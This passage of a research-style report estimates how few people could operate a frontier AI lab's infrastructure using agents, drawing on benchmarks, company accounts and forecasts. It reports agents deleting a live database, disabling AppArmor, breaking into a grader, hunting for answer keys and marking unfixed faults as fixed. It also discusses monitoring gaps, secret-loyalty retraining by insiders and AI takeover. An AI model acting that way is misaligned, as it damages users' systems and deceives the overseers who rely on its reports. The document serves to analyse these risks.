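A developer who gives careful instructions should expect much lower rates than these, since only one of the 32 versions is the fully explicit baseline. But people do give vague instructions, particularly to colleagues they trust to know what they mean. Ji and colleagues mention a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS in which an agent reportedly working on a test system deleted the live customer database and its backups.

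The usual protection is to make the agent ask for permission before it acts. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code's users approve 93% of these requests, according to Ji and colleagues. Many of the requests are surely harmless, but someone who approves nearly everything may stop reading closely. An agent that seldom stops to ask is also a weak safeguard against a leader's improper orders, although Ji and colleagues tested unclear instructions, not improper ones.

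### How well the tests cover the stack

The live tests described here use shops, chat services, booking systems and databases. None of them involves training a model on GPUs or serving a language model to users. These applications have much in common with a model-serving system, including queues, caches and overloaded machines, but they lack its chips and the software that computes the answers. The table gives the closest test for each of the four functions.

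| Function | Closest tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Scheduler, network and storage repairs in InfraBench | Best combination completed 78% of all attempts perfectly |
| | Disk errors in SREGym | No agent found the cause |
| Serving | Single services in Incident-Arena | Best configuration passed 60% to 65% |
| | One problem at a time in SREGym | Up to 78.5% repaired |
| | Overlapping faults in SRE-Marathon | At most 2.4% repaired in time |
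| Weight storage | Live databases in DBA-Bench, cited by Fu and colleagues | 17.9% repaired safely, compared with 93.4% for people |
| Security administration | Faults in database permissions in Incident-Arena | 43% of trials passed, all models together |
| | Mismatched keys in InfraBench | Almost no agent closed the incident properly |

The training row is the weakest match. Slurm and large storage systems are part of many training clusters, so an agent that can repair them has some of the skills needed. But in testing, the agent doesn't have to find out why a training run's error rate is climbing or decide whether to return to an earlier checkpoint. Testing that judgement would be expensive, because the effects of a wrong decision may appear only after days of computing on thousands of chips.

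The most realistic security case is the key mismatch in InfraBench, which Gao and colleagues took from an incident at a university computing centre. A rebuilt server had a new cryptographic key that didn't match the one on record, so other machines rejected it. Some agents saw the status "approved" and didn't compare the keys. Others corrected the keys but cut off another server. Even most of the successful agents left the incident marked as open, and the agents passed only 1 of 54 checks that it had been closed.

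Agents sometimes weakened security to finish another job. While setting up a storage system, two combinations got past one faulty rule by switching off AppArmor, a program that limits what other software may do, across seven machines. In an early version of Incident-Arena, where Fu and colleagues had accidentally left out some instructions for submitting an answer, Claude Opus 5 broke into the part of the system that graded it. An agent in charge of permissions would have much more opportunity to do either.

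ITBench, a 2025 test by Jha and colleagues, may come closest to routine security work. Of its 94 scenarios, 42 concern site reliability, and the others include security and compliance tasks. Checking a system against a written rule is a useful part of the job, but it is easier to specify than deciding whether a particular person should have access to the weights. ITBench's repair results also need caution, because Clark and colleagues report that a program that just kept restarting things could "solve" 8 of the 18 repair problems without fixing the fault.

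### How many faults would still reach a person

Suppose agents took over all the faults that automation now leaves to people and repaired 60% of them, roughly Astra's rate in Incident-Arena. At the scaled Llama 3 rate, escalations on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fall from 2.4 a week to about one. The chance of getting through a 64-hour weekend without an unrepaired fault would rise from 41% to about 70%, but the chance of getting through two weeks would be only 15%. On the least favourable reading of the Beam record, about ten faults a week would still need a person.

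Under the staffing formula, the work left for people in the first case would drop from about 14 hours a week to six. The crew would hardly shrink, because coverage and expertise would still determine its size.

The number of faults that agents hand over could fall much further than the number they leave unrepaired. If Astra's failures in practice resembled those in the test, every three weeks it would run out of time on about one fault, which a person could easily notice, and wrongly report about two others as fixed. Some of those faults would soon set off another alarm, but a setting that reverts at the next restart could go unnoticed for months. A manager who counted only the agent's requests for help might conclude that the company could do without most of its engineers.

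A developer could catch many of these failures with the kind of checks Fu and colleagues use. Software could watch the service for a while after each repair, restart the affected part and compare the settings with a list of permitted values. Escalations would increase at first, because people would hear about failures that had been hidden. The checks would work best for known kinds of fault, since for a new kind somebody first has to work out what a lasting repair would look like.

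Agents inside a developer might do considerably better than the tests suggest, because they could use the company's outage records and internal diagnostic tools. Incident-Arena restricts its agents' permissions and gives them only the information they need to start. Its tasks are also designed to expose weaknesses of current models, so the models' pass rate on ordinary faults is probably higher.

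But ordinary faults may be the wrong comparison, because a company can write scripts to handle the faults it knows well. The faults that still reach an engineer are the ones that restarting or undoing a change didn't fix. The new problems in SREGym may represent those faults better than the older problems do, and agents did much worse on the new problems.

The tests could overstate agents' abilities for other reasons too. The applications are small enough to run on one or a few machines, and several are public, so models may have seen their code in training. Incident-Arena confirmed in advance that a known set of changes would fix each task. A fault at a frontier developer may lie in a supplier's network or in hardware that has been on the market for only a few months, and it may have no quick fix. Agents also sometimes looked for the answers. In InfraBench, 22 of the 27 commands that reviewers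 flagged as risky were attempts to find or use the grading material, and one agent fetched the published solution.

Most of the tests also don't show how well people would do. Neither Incident-Arena nor SRE-Marathon includes a human score, and an engineer who had never seen the chat service might also fail many of the tasks within an hour. An agent with a 60% pass rate would be far behind experienced staff if they managed 95%, as the DBA-Bench figures suggest they might, but much closer to them if they managed 70%. For a crew deciding whether it can sleep through the night, though, the comparison with people matters less than the four in ten faults the agent doesn't fix.

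## What AI developers and small teams report from practice

Controlled tests leave out the outage records, colleagues and years of memory that an engineer can draw on at work. Most people who have written about using agents in real workplaces are employed by companies that sell them. These companies have a financial interest in showing that agents do useful work, and Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Their reports of failure go against that interest, so they deserve more trust than their success stories.

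### On call at Anthropic

At QCon London, a software engineering conference, in March 2026, Palcuie said that since about January he had been consulting Claude before checking his own monitoring graphs. But when people ask him whether Claude fixes Anthropic's incidents, he says no. His answer is more credible because he has an incentive to praise his employer's product, although engineers may like to think their jobs are hard to automate.

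Palcuie divides the work into observing what is happening, making sense of it, deciding what to do, and acting. He calls Claude superhuman at observing because it can run many searches at once and read logs as fast as they arrive. When one of the serving programs kept crashing, a teammate who was two or three months into the job and not yet trained for on-call work asked Claude to look at the logs. Claude found the failed line of code before Palcuie finished reading two pages of logs himself. It also counted the crashes and found that they occurred on two unrelated kinds of hardware.

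Claude is much worse at interpreting what it finds. It mistakes the recurring cache failure for a rush of customers and recommends more servers. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times, and he says a new colleague would probably believe its explanation. A written note can prevent this mistake, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in all the situations that nobody has written a note about.

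Claude has a similar weakness when it drafts reviews of past incidents. It gets about 80% of the way to a readable account, but it settles on one cause when there were several, and it lacks the history, such as why nobody tested the backup database. The team now tells Claude to leave a to-do note for a person wherever it is unsure, and a review becomes official only after someone has dealt with every note. This matters because Claude later reads the reviews, and one wrong explanation could mislead it in the next incident.

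Agents may also be unavailable during an outage, when a crew needs them most. According to Palcuie's conference biography, he has to fix Claude without Claude when it goes down. A developer could run a spare copy of the model in another company's cloud, but the same software bug might take down both. A crew that relied on agents for nearly everything would need either an independent backup or enough people to restart the service by hand.

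Agents have since taken on a larger role in another part of Anthropic. The company's article *Claude on call*, written mainly by the engineer Sachin Malhotra, describes how Claude responds to failures in continuous integration, the automatic tests that every change to the company's code must pass. The article also advertises Claude Tag, the product the team uses, and offers a kit for setting up a similar system.

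Claude reads the alerts and applies written criteria to decide whether a problem can wait until morning or should wake an engineer. Once an incident is open, several agents check logs, measurements and recent code changes in parallel. Claude posts its first analysis after a median of 14 minutes, and in the fastest cases it names the cause within four. Once, at 10 p.m., a colleague told Malhotra that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Claude traced this to a feature that someone had switched on that morning, and said that switching it off would be safe. The colleague did so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

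People still make most of the decisions that change the system. Claude usually proposes a fix as a code change, which the on-call engineer reviews, approves and deploys. Every change to Anthropic's code needs approval and has a named human owner. But Malhotra has also built an agent that releases new features gradually, raising or lowering their share of traffic on its own. It uses his permissions, so the records might show his name on changes he never looked at. Google rules out this arrangement for its own agents.

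Anthropic reports how quickly Claude produces an analysis but not how often the analysis is right, saying only that Claude doesn't always get it right the first time. Mistakes also do less harm here than in Palcuie's job, because a broken test system delays Anthropic's own engineers but doesn't cut off customers.

Malhotra's team may have found a partial answer to Palcuie's complaint. Claude keeps a file of lessons from every resolved incident and reads it before starting a new one. If a pattern recurs, the team works it into more detailed instructions, which run to 617 lines for one class of bug. After Malhotra jumped to a conclusion, Claude wrote a lesson about looking at the data before theorising. That lesson wouldn't have helped with the cache, because the data showed that requests really had doubled. The method should work best on faults that resemble earlier ones.

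For a small team, the main benefit is a lighter workload, since someone still has to respond at 10 p.m. But fewer people might be able to notice a problem, because an engineer may never hear about it if Claude doesn't wake them.

Experts could also become scarcer. Palcuie worries that if agents handle the easy incidents, junior engineers will lose the practice that prepares them for hard ones. Senior engineers who are no longer woken at night by incidents will have less reason to fix their causes. A developer might then need only six experts but have trouble training more.

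### Research and engineering

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works alone). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

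Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that relying on AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The index also doesn't count staff, so even a reading of 100% wouldn't show whether ten people or ten thousand were supervising Claude. If an engineer who used to do one task now supervises four, the company could employ fewer engineers or take on four times as many tasks.

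Anthropic's figures on monitoring its agents are more useful for estimating staffing needs. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, or nearly six for each employee. Software checks every action before it takes effect. That month it blocked one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second system reviews the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of those a week. If each took an hour to read, this would take little more than one full-time employee.

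Business Today reports that the second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so there must be 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. At most about one in a million reaches a person this way. Employees also see what their own agents produce, but nobody can watch 30,000 agents. Whoever sets the criteria for choosing the 50 cases therefore greatly influences what Anthropic's reviewers can notice. Outsiders might provide a check on that influence. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several organisations the same kind of access as its internal risk teams.

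METR had unusual access to Anthropic, spending 11 weeks examining its data and interviewing staff. METR accepts no payment for this work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Its understanding was that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic's researchers said they saw signs that this could change soon. For now, AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

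Employees' own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls and interviews, those using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If that held for the whole company, about 440 people could do the work of 5,300. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey at Anthropic for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

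Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives another reason for doubt. It presents a guess that AI progress would double if everyone worked about five times as fast. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and a true twelvefold gain should have increased it more.

A large gain on one task can shrink to a modest one for a team because of Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole speeds up by a factor of

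1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Suppose a team spends 80% of its time writing code and 20% reviewing it. Making the writing 12 times faster makes the team only 3.75 times faster, so a team of 100 could maintain its output with about 27 people, 20 of them reviewers. Even instant writing would make the team no more than five times faster. Something similar has happened at Anthropic, where human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. To shrink its team much further, a company would have to automate review, replacing the people best placed to notice tampering.

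OpenAI has also published results that suggest its agents are less independent. In September 2026 it reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. It later estimated that its agents succeed at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. If their success rate on the longer tasks is no higher, and if both figures count successes that had human help, the agents complete fewer than a quarter of the longer tasks without help.

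Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that its 80% horizon on real research tasks has stayed near 15 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about three hours on METR's tests, roughly 12 times as long. The lack of growth is a bigger problem for the projections than the low level, because a horizon that isn't growing has no doubling time from which to project a date.

The agents may have improved, though, while their tasks became harder. Employees who trust an agent more tend to give it vaguer instructions and more difficult problems, which alone could keep its success rate on two-hour tasks flat. Research also involves deciding what would count as a good result, whereas an engineer repairing a service usually knows what a working service looks like. Naam's reading is therefore weak evidence about operations, but it is a good reason not to assume that growth on benchmarks carries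 over to work inside a company.

### Retraining GPT-4 with five to ten people

In April 2025 OpenAI released a conversation between Sam Altman and three of the people who had built GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. Altman asked how small a team, picked from OpenAI's staff and using everything the company had learned since, could retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, who worked on the training of GPT-4.5, guessed five to ten people, compared with the hundreds that GPT-4.5 had taken.

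Nobody had tested that number, and the conversation was partly publicity for the new model. But Paino had some basis for his guess. OpenAI had since trained GPT-4o, a model roughly as capable as GPT-4, and he said training it had taken far fewer people because it reused much of the work done for GPT-4.5.

GPT-4.5 needed so many people largely because OpenAI had to change its systems to train it. No single cluster had enough computing power, so the run had to span several, and many teams had to combine their work in a short time. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* collects remarks from the conversation about this work. OpenAI did several very large trial runs to reduce the risk. Early in the real run, training was so slow that it was expected to take around two years, and that estimate fell only as engineers fixed one problem after another. Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect, said the run was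 at the edge of what the staff could keep up with.

The run also depended on judgement. The staff spent much of their time watching the error rate, and about half the things that looked really bad turned out to be fine. One type of crash was easy to dismiss because it happened only once every hundred or thousand training steps. When the engineers voted on the likely cause, the correct one came last. It was a bug in a basic addition function in PyTorch, a widely used AI software library, and fixing it also fixed several other faults that had seemed unrelated.

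A team repeating the run would start with that bug already fixed, the data and design chosen, and a good idea of what error rate to expect. It would also know that the plan works. Daniel Selsam, another of the researchers, said in the same conversation that knowing something is possible makes it much easier to do. Agents have shown a similar advantage when the results are already known. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. The best systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later.

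Paino's five to ten people would need other people's help to run the technical stack. They would have working clusters, cleaned data, and training software that many colleagues had written and still maintained. Other employees would manage the accounts and security, and suppliers' technicians would replace broken machines. The team could be small mainly because hundreds of people had already put what they knew into software and records. The estimate doesn't cover serving the model or protecting its weights. It also reflects little help from agents, which were much weaker in early 2025.

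Conspirators would have no use for a copy of GPT-4, since much better models are freely available. A leader who wanted to hide a secret loyalty in the company's latest model could repeat the last training run with altered data. That is mostly known work and needs no new design, and a team of five to ten people is small enough for the leader to choose every member for loyalty. Secrecy might be the hard part, because a second run would occupy a great many chips for weeks, and colleagues waiting for those chips would ask what was using them.

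### What other small teams have managed

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, is a recent example of how much one expert can do with agents. In 2026 Sumner, who created Bun, moved it from one programming language to another in 11 days, using about 50 agent workflows. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was testing his employer's product and had good reason to publicise a success.

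Porting suits agents unusually well because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and a large set of existing tests can check whether it does. Sumner had designed the original, so he could tell when an agent had misunderstood it. An engineer who had never seen Bun might have needed much longer. The 11 days also don't include maintaining the new code, and there may be much of it that no one has read closely.

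Even before AI agents, a small team could run a huge service. WhatsApp had about 450 million monthly users and 55 employees, 32 of them engineers, when Facebook agreed to buy it in February 2014. WhatsApp engineer Rick Reed said in a talk that year that about ten people both wrote and operated the server software, which ran on roughly 550 machines. That is close to the eight or nine people needed to keep two on duty at all hours.

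WhatsApp ran a simple service that passed messages between phones, usually deleted them from its servers after delivery, and showed no advertisements. The company rented its machines, so someone else replaced the broken ones. Even so, the service went down for more than three hours three days after Facebook announced it was buying WhatsApp. Jan Koum, the chief executive, blamed a router fault that had spread to the servers. A crew that only had to keep an existing AI model running might simplify its systems similarly by offering one model with few features. However, people remember WhatsApp because it succeeded, and similarly small teams whose services failed are harder to find.

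Twitter is a better guide to what happens when a company suddenly loses most of its staff. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 and dismissed about half of the employees within days. Many more resigned or lost their jobs later, and in April 2023 he told the BBC that the staff had shrunk from just under 8,000 to about 1,500. The site failed more often after the cuts, but it kept running, even though many former engineers had predicted that it would soon collapse.

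NetBlocks, a group that monitors the internet, counted at least four widespread outages at Twitter in February 2023, compared with nine in all of 2022. At the 2022 rate, a month would have four or more outages less than 1% of the time, but journalists may have asked about February because it was a bad month. On March 6, links and images stopped working for many users. Musk said that a small change had had massive consequences, and the newsletter Platformer reported that the only reliability engineer on the project responsible had made a bad configuration change.

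Missing knowledge harmed Twitter as much as missing labour did. On Christmas Eve 2022, Musk began closing a data centre in Sacramento after hearing that Twitter's other sites could take over. He later told his biographer Walter Isaacson that this was a mistake. Nobody had told him that Twitter's software contained 70,000 references to the Sacramento site, and some features were still broken months later.

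Twitter kept running partly because engineers who had since left had automated so much of it. Musk also kept changing the product, and some of the worst outages followed changes. A crew that froze its software could avoid many such outages. Conspirators might accept several outages a month if nobody outside the company could tell that anything else was wrong. But Twitter still had 1,500 people, far more than a handful, and it didn't have to train frontier models.

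### Whether agents have reduced staff

So far there is no clear sign that agents have shrunk the workforce of a frontier AI developer. Anthropic grew more than fivefold in under two years while its employees increasingly used Claude. Palcuie cited his team's vacancies as evidence that Claude couldn't yet replace an engineer on call. Yet Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, and it sees itself on that path, according to The Decoder.

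Anthropic was expanding so fast that its total headcount can't show how few people could operate its technical stack, but better data exist. Anthropic let METR examine headcount and records of which employees were behind which advances, according to METR's list, quoted by Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Headcount by function, published every few months, would show whether fewer people now run each part of the stack. The records of who contributed what could show how many employees the company would struggle to replace.

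Cheaper engineering may also create more work. Palcuie cites a 2023 post by an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who applied the Jevons paradox to software. The paradox is that people use more of a resource when greater efficiency makes it cheaper. If agents make code cheap to write, companies will write much more of it, their systems will become more complex, and more things will break in unfamiliar ways.

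Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If faults grew in proportion, agents would have to resolve 87.5% of them to keep the engineers' workload where it was. If agents resolved 60%, roughly the best result in the tests of live repairs, people would have more than three times as many faults to handle as before. Faults may grow more slowly than that, since agents can also write tests and find bugs before customers do. Palcuie raises the possibility that companies could use agents to simplify their systems, though he calls it a big "if".

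The Jevons argument helps explain why a growing company keeps hiring, but it is much less useful for estimating the minimum number of people needed to keep the stack running. A small group that had taken control could stop adding features and customers on the first day, which would end the work that comes from growth. The group would still inherit everything the company had already built, including parts that only departed colleagues or their agents had ever understood.

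## Forecasts of when so few people would suffice

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of how few people could run a frontier AI developer's technical stack, or of when a handful might be enough. *Capability is Half the Constraint*, a post on the blog Educating Silicon, attempts something similar for an ordinary company. It goes through the roles at Pointy, the blogger's old company, and estimates which of them AI could replace in 2028.

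Most forecasters predict when AI will be able to do a whole kind of work, such as writing software or doing research. Their dates range from 2027 to 2050, partly because they consider different kinds of work. None of the forecasts is specifically about running a developer's technical stack, so each has to be adapted before it can be used to estimate when a handful of people could do so.

### Software engineers and researchers

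The AI Futures Project, a group best known for a scenario called AI 2027, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI good enough that a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A developer could have an automated coder and still employ all its engineers, since no company has to make that choice.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) gave median dates of mid-2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Eli Lifland. Three months earlier, their medians had been late 2029 and early 2032. They moved their dates forward because new models had kept up the fast growth in time horizons, and because they now thought horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he assumed an automated coder would need from three years to one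 after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

If a year means about 2,000 working hours, the 80% horizon would have to double more than nine times from Claude Mythos Preview's three hours to reach one year. At four months per doubling, that would take until mid-2029, so growth would have to speed up further for Kokotajlo's date to hold.

An agent on the night shift could work with a shorter time horizon, because repairs take much less time than software projects. If horizons again double every four months, an eight-hour horizon at 99% reliability would arrive 10 to 14 months before a one-year horizon at 80%, based on the curves behind the 2028–2030 projection. By this measure, agents might be able to repair the stack before they could replace the people who write its software.

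By August the group wanted other ways to set the date, since nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any would. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added estimates from company revenue and from coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. The wait is then

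*T* = *D* × log2[(*U*₁ − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1)],

where *U*₀ is the uplift today, *U*₁ is the uplift at which an automated coder exists, and *D* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates were 2, 20 and five months, which give a wait of 21 months and a date of about May 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as something like a lower bound, and that would move the date to spring 2030. Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at 4 in an April survey, which would move it to autumn 2027. The revenue and time-horizon methods gave dates close to Kokotajlo's, which he found somewhat encouraging. But the forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance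 of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident, and lowered it to 60%.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward again within a week of METR's November report that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development by much. A company would prefer having such an AI and no human researchers to having the best human researchers in the world and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

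Extrapolating from the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its judgement about which experiments are worth running) gives a date by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude does gives late 2027, and from employees' reports of their own productivity, mid-2028.

The earliest date, a median of February 2027, comes from the group's full model. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it had historically, a figure based on their reading of METR's findings. Before the report, the chance of such a large speed-up was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. The February date therefore depends on futures at the extreme of the model's range, where its assumptions have been tested least. When the group also required a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted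 date moved later.

METR's report was the biggest reason for the new forecasts, but it is limited evidence for them. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true increase in Anthropic's pace was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

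Another reader of the same report, the blogger thezvi, is more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. If developers made no effort to slow down, he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

### Company targets and a survey of experts

OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, and it describes its progress as strong, according to The Indian Express. A company's target is weaker evidence than an outsider's forecast because the company can decide what counts as meeting it. In October 2026, 17 months before the deadline, OpenAI's agents were succeeding on fewer than half of its two- to four-hour research tasks.

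In May 2026 The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. That task is closer to the work of a crew. Taken literally, it would require the AI to design the model, prepare the data and keep the training run going through faults nobody had seen before. The AI would also need permission to use the chips and handle the weights. But it wouldn't have to serve the model to millions of customers or decide which employees should have access.

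The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, set a far more demanding standard. It asked when AI would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected this in 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. AI could run a technical stack for 20 years without meeting this standard if it remained mediocre at another occupation, such as negotiating treaties.

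But definitions explain only part of the gap between 2027 and 2050, because the forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will improve. The AI Futures Project also forecasts AI that at least matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is in most ways just as demanding. Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before METR's report, but half a year of news is unlikely to explain a two-decade difference.

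| Forecast | Date | What it would cover | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 | Writing the software for all four functions | On-call repairs, research decisions, control of weights and permissions |
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | Probably 2027 | The research part of training | Serving, weight storage, security administration |
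| OpenAI's automated researcher | Target of March 2028 | Some of the research part of training | Serving, weight storage, security administration |
| Successor built without people (Clark) | 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | All of training | Serving, most weight storage and security administration |
| AI that matches top experts (Lifland and colleagues) | 35–65% before 2028 | Desk work in all four functions | Physical repairs |
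| AI better than most professionals in every desk job (Forecasting Research Institute) | Expert median of 2050 | Desk work in all four functions, and every other desk job | Physical repairs |

Only the two broadest forecasts fully cover security administration and care of the weights, the tasks developers will probably hand over last. The other four could come true while a company still needed someone on duty around the clock to manage permissions and keys.

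### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposed a milestone that goes well beyond desk work, a self-sufficient AI population that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build data centres. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

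Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated those dates in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, for the magazine *Asterisk*. Lee, who wrote about how hard it is to measure time horizons, gave it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

Lee bases his case mostly on watching robots. Six years ago he went to see Starship's small wheeled robots deliver lunches at a university. They worked well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, perhaps because repairs and maintenance use up the profit. He expects humanoid robots to take longer. They break down often, and their hands are much worse than human hands. He thinks getting from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable machines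 would take 10 to 20 years.

Cotra thinks control software limits robots more than their bodies do. Factories already produce thousands of humanoid robots each year. If Cotra is right, better AI could make them much more useful, and production could grow from there. She also doubts that anyone can rule out a stranger route, in which very advanced AI invents tiny self-copying machines and would not need humanoid robots.

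One of Lee's examples also applies to computer operations. Ten years ago the software in Waymo's self-driving cars could handle 99% of situations, but it was very hard to predict how long the company would take to reach 99.99%. An agent that controls permissions or deletes old weights does no physical work, but it has to make the same final gains in reliability.

### Why a small crew could come much sooner

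Cotra and Lee also discussed how many people AI would still need before becoming self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems, counting everyone from miners to power-station staff. She wants someone to map their jobs and track the number as it shrinks. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, she argues, a few coerced or willing people could be enough for an AI takeover.

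She asked Lee whether a thousand unskilled people might be able to keep AI going, wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces through which the AI told them what to do. He agreed that this could work a decade or more before robots could do everything, but thought it would take tens of millions of people because the work is spread across so many places. If robots do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be at that mine to do the other 1%.

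Most work on a technical stack doesn't have this problem. An engineer in London can repair a service running in Iowa, so a company can pool the remaining work from many jobs and give it to a few people. If agents did 99% of the work of 600 engineers, the remaining 1% would add up to six full-time jobs. Those six people would have to understand what all 600 had been doing, which might be harder than finding time for the work. Data-centre technicians do have to be on site, like Lee's miners, but they work for the suppliers.

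The crew can also buy electricity, chips and spare parts from an economy of billions of people, so it doesn't have to sustain itself. Self-sufficient AI, as Cotra imagines it, would have to keep going for centuries, whereas conspirators might need only two weeks. Someone who agrees with everything Lee says about robots could still expect a handful of people to be able to run an AI developer before 2030.

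### What could bring the date forward

All the milestones in the table involve work that a crew could skip if it only had to keep an existing model running for two weeks. An automated coder has to write new software, and a superhuman researcher has to make discoveries. If the staffing formula for training clusters is even roughly right, six or eight people may already be enough to keep a model running for that long, though not for a year or as a public service with millions of users.

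Clark's milestone could also come later than the one that matters for a power grab. A leader who only wanted to repeat the last training run with altered data might need just five to ten people, if Paino's estimate for GPT-4 applies. Those people could make the decisions that agents get wrong.

Insiders also have better models than the public does. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had still not released when METR reported in November, according to The Indian Express. The oldest was at least three months old by then, which is three-quarters of the doubling time if the time horizon doubles every four months. A date projected from public models is therefore based on abilities that a developer's leaders had some time ago.

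### What could push it back

A developer might rebuild much of its stack while it automates its research, which would make the stack harder for a small crew to understand. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* considers a company with 200,000 superhuman AI coders, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, using numbers from the AI 2027 scenario. At that speed, each coder would do a year's work in about 12 days.

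The company would have several reasons to let agents rewrite the software that runs its machines. Much of today's infrastructure wastes computing power to save engineers' time, which would make less sense once labour was cheap. New chips and network equipment need new code. The company might also distrust software it had bought, or decide to leave a rented data centre for one it could guard better.

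Each rewrite would make some of the staff's experience useless. Palcuie's knowledge of the cache failure, for example, would no longer help once somebody replaced the cache. Faults that scripts now fix might come back in an unfamiliar form, and in tests agents did much worse on unfamiliar faults. The agents that wrote the new code might explain it better than any person could, but the crew would have to trust their explanations.

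Redwood Research is unsure whether any of this will happen. Agents might work as researchers at Google DeepMind do now, sending jobs to a scheduler that other people maintain. In that case, the old infrastructure would survive, along with the jobs of the people who maintain it. A company could then replace all its researchers without shrinking its operations staff, so a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 wouldn't imply a tiny operations staff that year. Insiders who had already taken control could avoid the rebuilding, at least for a while, by freezing the software.

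Unwritten knowledge is another obstacle. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which setting stops a particular machine from causing a problem. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because it is profitable, and that sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

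Cotra's reply is stronger for an AI developer than for a chip factory, because the developer's engineers leave code, logs and messages that an agent can read. But an agent shouldn't learn to handle encryption keys by trial and error.
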